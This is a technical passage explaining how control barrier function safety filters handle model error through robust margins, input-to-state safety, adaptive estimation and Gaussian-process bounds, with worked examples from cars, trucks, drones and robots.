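A designer who knows that the model is wrong, but not exactly how, can change the CBF condition in two ways. A robust barrier condition subtracts the worst effect that an error of up to a stated size could have, so the system stays in the safe set as long as the error stays within that bound. Input-to-state safety (ISSf) lets a disturbance push the system out of the set, but limits how far. An ISSf filter can run without a stated error bound, which a robust filter can't, but a bound is still needed to calculate how far the system may leave the set.

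### Subtracting the worst case

The true rate of change of h is the rate that the model predicts plus an error term ∇h·Δ, where Δ = Δf + Δg·u is the model error. Suppose the designer knows that the size of Δ never exceeds Δ̄. The error does the most harm when it points directly against the gradient of h, and it then lowers ḣ by ‖∇h‖Δ̄. The robust condition subtracts this amount in advance:

∇h·(f + gu) − ‖∇h‖Δ̄ ≥ −α(h)

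Any action that meets this condition keeps the true ḣ at or above −α(h) for any error within its bound, so the ordinary CBF proof applies to the real system. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, Kamaldar (2026) credits Jankovic (2018) as one source of this approach. Kamaldar uses a version for errors of a known form with only a few unknown constants. The filter subtracts the worst case over a set of candidate values for those constants.

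For the braking car, the deceleration b is an unknown constant between 6 and 8 m/s². As the previous section showed, brakes of 6 m/s² cannot keep the car inside the set given by h = d − v²/16. The robust condition therefore has no solution on the boundary of that set, and the designer has to change h. With h = d − v²/12, the worst-case rate is −v + vu, so full braking satisfies the condition. At 20 m/s, this increases the required gap from 25 m to 33.3 m. A robust condition preserves the original set only if the actuators have enough reserve to correct the worst error.

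If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the theorem no longer applies. A car that starts braking fully 33.3 m from the wall hits it at 11.5 m/s.

### What a loose bound costs

Kamaldar simulated a car that must keep the 1.8-second gap from the previous section, so h = D − 1.8v. Air and rolling resistance slow the car by an amount that depends on three unknown coefficients. The robust filter used only an upper bound of 20 on the length of the vector formed by these coefficients. The gap was always at least 2.81 m longer than the rule required, and 6.27 m longer on average.

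Much of this caution comes from the shape of the error set, a ball of radius 20 around zero. Air resistance helps the car brake, but the ball also contains negative coefficients, which describe air pushing the car forwards, and the filter must also keep the car safe in that case. For a car following steadily at 10 m/s, the paper's equations give an extra gap of 2.81 m. If the designer also specifies that resistance is never negative, the worst case is no resistance, and the same calculation gives 0.62 m.

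A loose bound can also leave the filter with no action to choose. In another of Kamaldar's simulations, a drone has to fly through a 0.4 m gap between two round obstacles in a steady wind. The wind pushes with 1.8 newtons, but the robust filter allows for up to 3. For a drone hovering in the middle of the gap, the condition for the left obstacle requires a thrust of at least 1.04 newtons to the right, and the condition for the right obstacle requires at least as much to the left. No thrust satisfies both, though one would if the bound were 1.96 newtons or less. The filter stops the drone before it enters the gap.

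### Letting the system leave by a bounded amount

Engineers often deal with disturbances by adding a buffer to the safety limit. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) sought to calculate how large the buffer must be. They consider a disturbance d that enters through the actuators, so when the filter chooses u, the machine carries out u + d. A set h ≥ 0 is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance of size at most δ, the system stays in the slightly larger set h ≥ −γ(δ). The function γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0, so without a disturbance the system stays in the original set.

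An ordinary safe controller may lack this property. In one example, the dynamics are ẋ = −x + x²u, and x must not exceed 2. With u = 0, x decays from 2 towards zero, so applying no control is safe. But the dynamics multiply any disturbance added to u by x². A small constant disturbance of 1 therefore makes x grow at a rate of 2 when x = 2, and x then reaches infinity in about 0.7 time units.

Let L_g h stand for ∇h·g, the strength of the action's effect on h. The disturbance lowers ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, which has no limit if L_g h has none. The ISSf condition adds a term that grows faster than this:

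∇h·f + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

The designer picks the positive number ε, and a smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. (Kolathaya and Ames multiply by their ε instead of dividing.) With the disturbance included, the true rate satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ

Completing the square turns the last two terms into (‖L_g h‖/√ε − √ε δ/2)² − εδ²/4. The square is never negative, so

ḣ ≥ −α(h) − εδ²/4

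The right-hand side no longer contains L_g h. If α(h) = κh, it is zero at h = −εδ²/(4κ), so h cannot fall below that level. In the example, adding the action −x² corresponds to ε = 1, and the theorem guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25 under a disturbance of size 1. In fact, x does not pass 2, because it now falls at a rate of 14 at x = 2.

The bound is easiest to check on the system ẋ = u + d with h = x and κ = 1. Suppose the agent always tries to lower x, so the filter applies the smallest action it allows. The table shows where x settles.

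| Setting | x with no disturbance | x with d = −1 | Guaranteed lower limit for δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 0 | −1 | none from this theorem |
| ε = 4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| ε = 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ε = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.125 |

The guarantee is exact at ε = 2 and conservative at other values of ε. The second column shows the drawback of the added term, which keeps the system away from the boundary even when there is no disturbance.

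### One controller, two guarantees

For this system, a robust filter designed for disturbances of size 1 requires u − 1 ≥ −x. The ISSf filter with ε = 1 requires the same, so both theorems apply to the same controller. The robust theorem guarantees that x never falls below 0 if δ is at most 1. The ISSf theorem guarantees only x ≥ −0.25 in that case, but it also covers larger disturbances. If δ is 3, it guarantees x ≥ −2.25, and the lowest value x can actually reach is −2.

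An engineer can therefore install an ISSf filter without knowing δ. But the limit −εδ²/(4κ) depends on δ, so without a value for δ, the theorem guarantees only that a bounded disturbance causes a bounded excursion. An excursion of 2.25 may be harmless for a room's temperature but fatal for a car. The limit grows with δ², so an engineer who underestimates the disturbance by a factor of three underestimates the limit by a factor of nine.

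Kolathaya and Ames also restrict their definition to disturbances below some maximum size. Some available input must satisfy the condition at every state in the enlarged set, and a large disturbance may push the system to states where none does. This restriction is important when actuators are limited. For the car with h = d − v²/16, L_g h equals v, so on the boundary the ISSf condition requires a brake setting of at least 1 + v/ε, which is more than full braking for every choice of ε. The designer therefore has to start from a smaller set, as with a robust condition, and needs at least a rough value of δ to choose its size.

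### Tuning the added term for a truck

In the previous section, a 10 percent downhill slope left a car with unlimited brakes and κ = 5 up to 35 cm short of its 1.8-second gap. Adding the ISSf term with ε = 2 reduces the shortfall to about 3 cm, but on a level road it makes the car keep a gap 32 cm longer than the rule requires.

Tunable ISSf reduces this conservatism by letting ε depend on h. One choice is ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), which is small near the boundary and large far inside the set, where the added term therefore fades. For the same car, ε₀ = 2 and λ = 5 reduce the extra gap on a level road to 15 cm and the shortfall on the slope to about 1 cm. The derivation still works if ε never decreases as h increases. The equation κh = −ε(h)δ²/4 then has exactly one solution, and h cannot fall below it.

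Alan, Taylor and colleagues developed this version for a heavy truck that follows another vehicle and receives data about its motion. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), they tested it in a detailed truck simulator. A controller designed for a model without disturbances avoided a crash but let h become negative. With the added term and ε₀ = 1.5, h stayed positive, but the truck kept longer gaps even at constant speed. The researchers say this would probably encourage other drivers to cut in, a safety problem that h does not measure.

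*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies ISSf to a real truck. Repeated runs with the same controller gave very similar results. The truck's acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration, and the researchers treated this difference as a disturbance at the input. They modelled it from the recorded signal and used ISSf to design a more robust controller, which they then tested on the truck. The theory suits this case well because the error enters through the actuators and the missing δ can be obtained from the measurements. But the measurements cover only that truck under the test conditions, and a heavier load could produce a larger δ.

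### When the error grows with the action

Brakes that deliver 75 percent of the commanded force cause no error while the car coasts and the largest error under full braking. Engineers call this a multiplicative error, and it belongs to the Δg·u part of the model error. A fixed bound describes this error poorly because the filter's own correction increases it.

Suppose the model is ẋ = −1 + u, the constraint is x ≥ 0, and the real actuator delivers only three quarters of u. At x = 0 the ordinary filter chooses u = 1, and x falls at a rate of 0.25. If a designer measures this error and adds a margin of 0.25, the filter chooses u = 1.25, but the larger action raises the error to 0.31, so x still falls. The margin has to be 1/3. If the actuator loses a fraction ρ of the action, the margin has to be ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 for an actuator that loses half and 9 for one that loses nine tenths.

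The designer can instead bound the error by a₀ + a₁‖u‖ and subtract ‖∇h‖(a₀ + a₁‖u‖) in the robust condition. Dean and colleagues' correction for measurement error has the same form. Subtracting this term usually makes the optimisation slightly harder than a quadratic program. If ‖∇h‖a₁ is at least as large as ‖L_g h‖, the possible harm from a larger action is at least as large as its intended benefit, so increasing the action never makes the condition easier to meet.

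A fixed error bound works when the action has a limit. On the wet road, a bound of 2 m/s² covers every brake setting up to full braking, but the filter then allows for the full 2 m/s² even when the car is hardly braking.

### Errors that the actuators cannot cancel

*Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots* (Daş and Burdick, 2024) separates the model error into two parts. The matched part has the same effect on the state as some change in the action, so the right action could cancel it. The unmatched part acts in directions that the actuators do not directly affect. The paper's example is a robot on tracks, which can drive forwards or backwards and turn. The robot can compensate for lengthwise slip by driving faster, but if it slides sideways, neither control can push it back directly.

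The ISSf derivation covers only matched disturbances, because it multiplies d by L_g h. If the wall moves towards the car at 1 m/s, it changes the distance directly, while the brakes change only the speed, so the disturbance is unmatched. In the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop from 20 m/s, the wall moves 2.5 m closer. The wall is still moving after the car has stopped, but the ISSf term for the car, v²/ε, shrinks as the car slows down and is zero when it is parked.

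A robust condition can account for the moving wall by subtracting 1 m/s from the predicted ḣ. This makes the filter brake earlier, but it can't save a parked car that is unable to reverse, because no input satisfies the condition once the wall is close enough.

When the barrier function has a high relative degree, an unmatched disturbance may appear in an earlier derivative of h than the action does. The filter's condition then contains the disturbance's rate of change, as for the boat in the changing current. Daş and Burdick handle disturbances that appear at most one derivative before the action, and they require a bound on that rate.

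### Estimating the error while the system runs

A fixed worst-case bound wastes room whenever the error is smaller than the bound. Daş and Burdick's filter estimates the current error by comparing the measured motion with the motion that the model predicts. The estimate Δ̂ follows the true error Δ according to

dΔ̂/dt = Λ(Δ − Δ̂)

where Λ is a positive setting that determines how quickly the estimate catches up. The filter does not need to measure dx/dt for this, because an equivalent formula uses only the state, the action and the model.

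The estimate starts at zero, so the first estimation error is the whole model error, at most Δ̄. If the model error never changes faster than L, then after time t the estimation error is at most

Δ̄e^(−Λt) + (L/Λ)(1 − e^(−Λt))

The first term decays to zero, and the second approaches L/Λ because the estimate lags behind the changing error. In Daş and Burdick's robot experiment, Δ̄ was 1.5, L was 0.5 and Λ was 4, so the formula starts at 1.5, falls to about 0.15 after one second and approaches 0.125. The filter adds the estimated effect ∇h·Δ̂ to the predicted ḣ and subtracts a worst case only for the remaining estimation error.

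They tested the method on a tracked robot on a slope of about 25 degrees, with patches of carpet that made the tracks slip unevenly. The robot had to keep its distance from an edge. It left the safe set with the ordinary CBF filter but stayed inside with the estimator, and the measured estimation error remained within its theoretical bound. This is useful evidence from a real machine, but it covers only one robot on one slope.

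The robot's filter used a second version of the theorem, whose condition does not contain Δ̄. But with the experiment's settings, that version requires h to start at no less than half the square of the initial estimation error. The estimate starts at zero, so this error equals the initial model error, and the designer needs to know something about its size to check the requirement. In the experiment h started at 1, so the requirement held only if the initial error was at most 1.41. The assumed bound of 1.5 does not ensure that, although a robot at rest probably has a much smaller error.

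Multiplicative errors are also hard for an estimator to handle. On the wet road, the car's brakes cause no error until the filter uses them, so there is nothing to estimate while the car coasts. If the filter goes from coasting to full braking in 0.1 s, the error changes by 2 m/s², so L must be at least 20 m/s³. With Λ = 4, the guaranteed estimation error then approaches 5 m/s², which is worse than the designer's original fixed bound of 2 m/s². A faster estimator would help, but by the time it detects weak brakes, the car may already need more room to stop than it has.

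### Adapting to unknown constants

An adaptive CBF uses more knowledge of the form of the error. Kamaldar's method assumes the model ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u, where the designer knows f, F and G exactly and θ is a list of unknown constants, such as drag coefficients. The filter continuously updates an estimate of θ and enforces the ordinary CBF condition using the current estimate, with no margin for error.

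The ordinary safety proof does not cover this, because a wrong estimate can make the predicted ḣ higher than the true ḣ. Kamaldar's proof instead tracks the sum of a barrier term, −ln(h/(1 + h)), a measure of the distance from the goal, and the squared estimation error. The update rule cancels the terms in the sum's derivative that involve the unknown error, so the sum stays finite over any finite time. Since the barrier term becomes infinite at h = 0, h never reaches zero.

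Near the boundary, part of the update grows roughly like 1/h and pushes the estimate towards values of θ that predict a lower ḣ. The filter therefore becomes more conservative as the danger increases, whether or not the new estimate is closer to the truth, so safety does not depend on learning θ correctly. In the cruise-control simulation, the estimates never converged to the true coefficients, but h stayed positive. The adaptive filter's smallest extra gap was 0.17 m and its average was 0.53 m, compared with 2.81 m and 6.27 m for the robust filter. In the drone simulation, the drone flew through the gap with the adaptive filter, whereas the robust filter had stopped it.

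These savings depend on strong assumptions. The constants must not change, and their true values must lie within a known bound. The proof that the filter can always find an action assumes actuators without limits and requires the action to affect h directly in every safe state. G must also be known, which excludes the wet-road car because its unknown brake strength multiplies the action. All the tests were simulations, and Kamaldar calls hardware trials essential because noise, delays and actuator limits occur together there. A car at 10 m/s would travel about 2 m during an unmodelled brake delay of 0.2 s, far more than the 0.17 m that the adaptive filter left.

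*Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function* (Michel, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less about the form of the error. For a constraint y ≥ y_min, its filter fits the local model ẏ = F + βu to recent measurements and calculates a margin Δ̂ₘ from the recent prediction errors. Subtracting Δ̂ₘ from the condition has the same effect as raising y_min by Δ̂ₘ/κ.

In one set of simulations, y had to stay above 0.4 while the controller pushed it lower. With one way of calculating the margin, y stayed 0.025 above the limit for κ = 2 but fell 0.30 below it for κ = 5. When the filter instead selected from five candidate values of β at each step, y stayed 0.013 above the limit for κ = 5. Michel and colleagues leave formal safety guarantees to future work. The robust theorem requires a bound on the error at the next moment, but their margin describes only the errors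 at the last few moments.

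## How is a Gaussian process used in a barrier condition?

Measurements show the model error only at states and actions the system has already tried. Gaussian process (GP) regression estimates the error at other states by assuming that nearby states have similar errors. For any state, it gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large far from them. The filter adds μ to the predicted ḣ and subtracts a margin of βσ, so the margin is wide only where data are scarce.

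A learned bound can be much tighter than a fixed one. But the designer still has to supply a valid barrier function h, and the filter may find no safe action if the data don't show how the system responds to the actions that would protect it.

### Estimating the error between measurements

A GP treats the unknown error as a random function whose values at any finite set of states follow a joint normal distribution. The designer describes this distribution with a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the errors at states x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

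k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of the error, and ℓ is how far the state must move before the error can change substantially. Given some noisy measurements, the estimate and its variance at a new state x are

- μ(x) = k\*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹z
- σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k\*

The list z contains the measured errors, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The matrix K holds the kernel values between every pair of measured states, k\* holds those between x and each measured state, and I is the identity matrix.

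Suppose a model predicts a car's acceleration with an error that depends on speed. The designer picks s = 1 m/s² and ℓ = 5 m/s. A single measurement at 20 m/s, with noise of 0.1 m/s², gives an error of −0.5 m/s².

| Speed (m/s) | Estimated error μ (m/s²) | Standard deviation σ (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 25 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| 35 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the measurement, σ returns to s and μ returns to zero, which leaves the nominal model's prediction unchanged. A second measurement at 25 m/s would reduce σ there to about 0.1.

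The formula for σ does not contain z, so σ depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values. A measurement that is inconsistent with all the others reduces σ as much as one that agrees with them. The kernel also affects σ. With ℓ = 20 m/s, the same single measurement would give a σ of 0.26 at 25 m/s instead of 0.80.

### Learning the dynamics or only ḣ

The designer can fit a GP to the error in each component of the dynamics, or fit one GP to the error in ḣ. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses the second option. The error in ḣ is easier to learn because it is a single number, however many state variables the system has.

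The error in the predicted ḣ is also easy to measure. If h falls from 1.00 to 0.93 m in 0.1 s, the average ḣ was −0.7 m/s. If the nominal model predicted −0.4 m/s, the error is −0.3 m/s. The interval should not be too short, because dividing by it magnifies sensor errors. If each reading of h can be off by 1 cm, the measured error can be off by 0.2 m/s over 0.1 s, and by 2 m/s over 0.01 s.

The disadvantage is that the learned error is specific to one h, so changing the barrier function requires fitting the GP again. In *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025) learn the error in the dynamics instead, so the controller that proposes actions can also use the estimate to perform its task better. But their filter has to combine a separate error bound for each component of the state, and it assumes that the errors in all components are in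 the harmful direction at once.

If h has relative degree 2, the condition also contains the second derivative of h. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses linear functions α in the chain of conditions. The chain then reduces to ḧ + (k₁ + k₂)ḣ + k₁k₂h ≥ 0, and the errors in the two derivatives add up to one residual that a GP can learn. Gutierrez and Hoagg avoid the error in ḣ by assuming that the unknown part of the dynamics does not appear in an earlier derivative than the action. A car with unknown air resistance meets this assumption, but the boat in an unknown current does not.

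### The condition

Let Δ be the true ḣ minus the predicted ḣ. If β is large enough, a question for the next section, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error Δ lies within βσ of μ. The true ḣ is then at least the predicted ḣ + μ − βσ, so the filter requires

predicted ḣ + μ − βσ ≥ −α(h)

If the error bound holds, any action that meets this condition also meets the ordinary CBF condition on the real system. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with probability at least 0.95 for all states, actions and dataset sizes at once, so the risk that it fails does not build up from step to step during a run.

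Suppose the predicted ḣ equals the action u, the estimated error μ is −0.3, and β is 2. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition is u − 0.3 − 2σ ≥ 0. Where σ is 0.1, u must be at least 0.5, of which 0.3 corrects the estimated error and 0.2 is margin. Where σ is 0.5, u must be at least 1.3. If u cannot exceed 1, no action meets the condition where σ is 0.5, and the filter can guarantee safety at the boundary only where σ is at most 0.35.

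Stopping short of the boundary does not solve the problem. With α(h) = h and σ = 0.5, the condition at h = 0.3 allows u = 1, but this guarantees only that ḣ ≥ −0.3. So h may keep falling, and an instant later the condition may have no solution. The filter needs better data before the system gets that close.

### When the uncertainty grows with the action

In this example σ is the same for every action. This is correct if the only error is in the drift f, as many earlier GP methods assumed. If the car's mass is unknown, there is also an error in g, because the mass determines how much each newton of braking force slows the car. The action multiplies that error, so σ should grow with the size of the action.

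To represent this, Castañeda and colleagues use a kernel that gives the drift and each component of the action their own smooth error function. The estimate μ is then linear in the action, and the variance σ² is quadratic in it. For a single action u, if the remaining uncertainties about the drift and the action are independent,

σ = √(σ_f² + σ_g²u²)

Here σ_f is the uncertainty about the drift's effect on ḣ, and σ_g is the uncertainty about the effect of each unit of action. The table continues the example with σ_f = 0.1, β = 2 and μ = −0.3, and shows the smallest action that meets the condition at h = 0.

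| σ_g | Smallest u that the filter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 1.58 |
| 0.45 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | none |

At σ_g = 0.5, each extra unit of action raises the predicted ḣ by 1, but for large actions it also widens the margin by nearly 1. The total increase in ḣ is always smaller than the margin, so removing the actuator limits would not help.

The square root also changes the optimisation problem. When g is known, βσ is a fixed number at each state, so the condition is linear in u and the filter solves a quadratic program as before. When g is uncertain, βσ is the length of a vector whose entries are linear in u. The condition keeps this length below a linear expression, which makes it a second-order cone constraint, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program (SOCP). This is still convex, so standard solvers handle it quickly. In the cruise-control simulation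 of Castañeda and colleagues, a laptop took about 7.4 ms per step.

### When the cone program has a solution

An ordinary CBF condition always has a solution if h is a valid CBF and the model is exact. The cone constraint may have none, even if h is valid for the real system, because the data may be too poor to identify a safe action.

Castañeda and colleagues give an exact test for whether a solution exists. The most useful part of the test is that if the expected increase in ḣ grows faster than the margin βσ as the action gets larger in some direction, a large enough action in that direction meets the condition. For a single action, this requires βσ_g < |ĝ|, where ĝ is the estimated effect of one unit of action on ḣ. In the table, ĝ is 1 and β is 2, so σ_g must be below 0.5. The designer must therefore be confident about the sign of the action's effect, which for the car with two unlabelled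 pedals means being confident about which pedal is the brake.

With several actions, the filter computes the matrix

β²Σ_g − ĝᵀĝ

where Σ_g holds the variances and covariances of the estimated effects, and ĝ is now a row of estimates. A suitable direction exists exactly when the smallest eigenvalue λ of this matrix is negative, and the corresponding eigenvector gives one. Suppose a unit of braking raises ḣ by an estimated 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a unit of steering raises it by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 2 and independent uncertainties, braking alone fails the test because 2 × 0.6 exceeds 1. But λ is −0.48, and its eigenvector combines about 1.8 units of steering with each unit of braking. The backup direction relies mainly on the weaker action because its effect is better known.

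If λ is zero or positive, the cone program can still have a solution in states where the system needs little control to stay safe. For example, u = 0 meets the condition at h = 1 when σ_g = 0.5 and α(h) = h. Castañeda and colleagues warn against relying on such states, since the system may later reach a state where it needs a control action.

The proof assumes the action can be arbitrarily large, so a negative λ does not guarantee a solution within real actuator limits. With σ_g = 0.4, λ is negative, but the filter needs u = 1.58. For the car with h = d − v²/16, full braking at the boundary gives a true ḣ of exactly zero, so with any remaining uncertainty, no available action satisfies the filter's condition, even after the GP has learned the correct braking effect. As with a fixed error bound, the designer has to start from a smaller set.

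### Learning in episodes

Castañeda and colleagues tested the cone program on a simulated car that has a target speed of 24 m/s and must keep a 1.8-second gap behind a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car's true mass is 3,300 kg, twice the 1,650 kg in the nominal model, and its resistance coefficients are also twice the model's. The acceleration due to resistance is force divided by mass, so the two changes cancel and the model's drift is exactly right. The error is entirely in g, because each newton of braking slows the car half as much as the model predicts. The simulation therefore directly tests the case that methods with a known g leave out.

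A controller using the nominal model broke the gap rule after about 7 seconds. The researchers fitted a GP to the data from that run, then drove again with the cone program until it had no solution. They added the new data and repeated the process. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the cone program had a solution throughout a complete run. The car kept the gap for the whole run and performed almost as well as it did with a controller that used the true dynamics.

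During these episodes, the cone program always became infeasible before the car violated the constraint. Infeasibility therefore served as a warning, but the researchers responded by ending the episode, which is not possible on a motorway. They also let the first run continue until the car violated the constraint, so the method learned to be safe here through training that was itself unsafe.

### Braking in order to learn about the brakes

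*Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method that chooses when to collect data. A car cruising on an open road uses little or no braking, so its measurements may contain little information about the brakes' effect. If it then comes up behind another car, σ_g can be too large for the cone program to find a safe action.

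The algorithm therefore computes λ at every step, even when the car is far from danger:

- If λ is safely below zero, the car carries out the cone program's action, which is the driver's command unless that command breaks the condition.
- If λ rises to a threshold just below zero, the car acts in the backup direction, measures the result and adds it to the data.
- At regular intervals, the car also records a measurement of whatever it is doing, so that the filter does not become too restrictive.

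The car learns more from a larger test action. With σ_f = 0.1, σ_g = 0.5 and measurement noise of 0.1, a test action of 0.1 reduces σ_g only to 0.47, because noise and uncertainty about the drift hide most of the effect. A test action of 1 reduces it to 0.14. The proof that one measurement is enough to keep λ negative requires a large enough test action, so it again assumes that the actuators can deliver one.

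Under these assumptions, Castañeda and colleagues prove that λ stays negative along the whole trajectory. The cone program therefore always has a solution (a property called recursive feasibility), and the system stays in the set h ≥ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, even in regions with no earlier data. They also prove that the filter's action does not change too abruptly as the state changes, which the CBF safety proof requires.

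An earlier version of the paper, *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), reports a cruise-control simulation that shows the effect of these deliberate measurements. The car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the car in front, with no previous data. With the full algorithm, it kept the required gap. When the researchers removed the measurements in the backup direction but kept the regular ones, λ became positive, the cone program no longer had a solution as the car approached the one in front, and the car failed to keep the required gap.

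The drawback is that the car occasionally brakes on an open road. When the algorithm started with a dataset that already described the effect of braking, it kept the car safe without any test braking. An engineer who can measure the brakes on a closed track therefore has good reason to do so first, especially since the simulation does not include a following car, whose driver might not expect the braking.

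### Updating the model every millisecond

A GP becomes slower as data accumulate. Computing the matrix inverse from scratch takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, and a system that records a measurement every millisecond collects 60,000 in a minute. Gutierrez and Hoagg therefore keep 100 points and replace one at each update. They also update the existing inverse instead of recomputing it, so the time grows with the square of the number of points rather than the cube.

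Half of the points describe the region around the current state, so that the GP can adapt to it, and the other half retain information about other regions. Each new measurement joins the local half, and the local point that contributes least to the current estimate becomes a candidate for the other half. The algorithm then compares the candidate with the points already in that half and deletes whichever is most similar to the rest of the data.

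Their filter assumes that g is known, so it needs no cone program. Unlike the probabilistic error bound of Castañeda and colleagues, its bound holds with certainty if the measurement noise and a measure of the error function's roughness both stay below known limits.

Gutierrez and Hoagg tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target that swings to 99 percent of that limit. Friction and spring forces were unknown. They compared three versions:

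- With the learned estimate and bound in the filter, and the learned estimate in the tracking controller, the pendulum followed the target.
- With the learned values in the filter only, it stayed within the limit but did not follow the target.
- With the initial estimate and bound in the filter, and the learned estimate in the controller, it followed the target except near the limit, where the filter held it back.

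All three versions satisfied the constraint. The initial error bound already kept the pendulum safe, so the GP only improved performance in this experiment. The paper's settings give an initial bound of about 1,005 rad/s², roughly 20 times the actual error of about 50 rad/s² when the pendulum is at rest at 45 degrees.

The filter could use such a loose bound because its corrections had no limit. Offsetting the initial bound at the edge of the safe set would take more than 30 times the largest command that the tracking controller may propose. If the motors could not deliver this, the initial filter would have no action guaranteed to be safe, and learning a tighter bound would matter for safety as well.

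The second simulation, a wheeled robot driving among four obstacles on a slope, gave a similar result. All three versions avoided the obstacles, but only the fully learned one reached its goals. With the initial bound, the filter always overrode the controller.

### What the designer still has to know

A GP removes the need for a fixed bound on the error at each state, but the designer still has to know that the action enters the dynamics linearly, which derivative of h the action first affects, and either the exact g or a suitable kernel for the error in g. The GP's error bounds also require a limit on the measurement noise and an assumption about how smooth the unknown functions are.

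The online algorithm needs a negative λ at the start as well. Before there are any data, σ_g equals s, the typical error size the designer chose for the action's effect. With β = 2, s must be less than half the predicted effect. The designer therefore has to trust the nominal model enough to be sure which way the action pushes h, or collect a few measurements near the starting state by some other safe means.

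*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* removes this last requirement. Its filter also combines a CBF with a learned model, but it explores when the condition has no solution, and uses the CBF to choose which data to collect. The method provably keeps the system safe without a nominal model or a backup controller, but it assumes that the true dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions defined by the kernel.

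Every filter in this section also depends on a valid barrier function h. Castañeda and colleagues assume that theirs is a CBF for the real system, and in their simulations they design it from the nominal model. This works for the 1.8-second gap because their simulated car has no limit on its braking force, so a car with twice the expected mass can apply twice the force. If the force were limited, doubling the mass would double the stopping distance, and the gap might be too short.

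The GP cannot correct such a mistake because it learns the error in ḣ, while h itself stays fixed. On the wet road, a GP with perfect data would give the filter the true braking effect, but the set defined by h = d − v²/16 would still be too large for the real brakes.

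## When can a learned error bound be trusted?

A learned error bound covers states the system has never visited, so it rests on an assumption about how the unknown error behaves there. In the Gaussian-process filter, which subtracts a margin of βσ from the predicted ḣ, β encodes that assumption. A formula gives a provably valid β, but it requires the norm of the unknown error, a number that engineers can't measure or derive from physics. Other methods avoid the norm by assuming instead, for example, that the error's steepness is limited or that future errors will resemble past ones.

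### Where β comes from

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, assemble from earlier results a formula for β that a computer can evaluate. For noise variances below 1, it can be written as

β = ‖Δ‖ₖ + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

K is the kernel matrix from the previous section, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and R bounds the spread of the real noise. If the noise is normally distributed, R can be its standard deviation. The second term, which the filter can compute, allows for this noise. For the car in the previous section, with one measurement, noise of 0.1 m/s² and δ = 0.05, the term is about 3.3.

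The first term, ‖Δ‖ₖ, is the norm of the unknown error function Δ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and their limits. The norm measures how large Δ is and how sharply it varies, relative to the kernel's height s and length scale ℓ. Even without measurement noise, the GP's estimate can be wrong by up to ‖Δ‖ₖ standard deviations, because Δ can rise or fall between the measured states.

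Suppose the error in the car's acceleration is a single bump of width w, exp(−(v − 20)²/2w²), which peaks at 1 m/s² when the speed v is 20 m/s. The kernel has s = 1 m/s² and ℓ = 5 m/s. The bump's norm is 1 when w = 5 m/s, 1.10 when w = 4 m/s and 1.64 when w = 3.6 m/s. When w = 3.5 m/s, the bump lies outside the kernel's space, so it has no finite norm and the theorem gives no valid β. Yet the bumps of width 3.6 and 3.5 m/s never differ by more than about 0.02 m/s², a fifth of the measurement noise.

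Knowing that the error never exceeds 1 m/s² does not put an upper limit on the norm, because a small function can still vary sharply. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation. They find no way to turn realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound, except in trivial cases. Numerical methods generally give only lower bounds, and many need exact function values, which noisy measurements don't provide.

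### What happens when β is too small

The experiments of Fiedler and colleagues concern safe Bayesian optimisation, which relies on the same GP bounds as the barrier filters. Such an algorithm might tune a controller by trying settings one after another on the real machine, but it must never try one whose performance falls below a safety limit. The best-known example, SafeOpt, tries only settings it can certify from the lower bound μ − βσ and a known limit on how quickly performance changes between settings. A β that is too small undermines both SafeOpt and a barrier filter, although the failure rates may differ.

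Published implementations of such algorithms have set β to a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical values seemed too cautious. Users cannot safely find the right constant by trial and error, because a trial with too small a β may break the safety limit.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bound alone. For each of 100 random functions with a norm of 10, they fitted a GP to 100 noisy samples and repeated this 10,000 times. With β = 2, the function left its supposed bounds in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 repetitions, and the number varied widely between functions. The samples came from only a quarter of the range over which the researchers checked the bound, so the test included regions without data.

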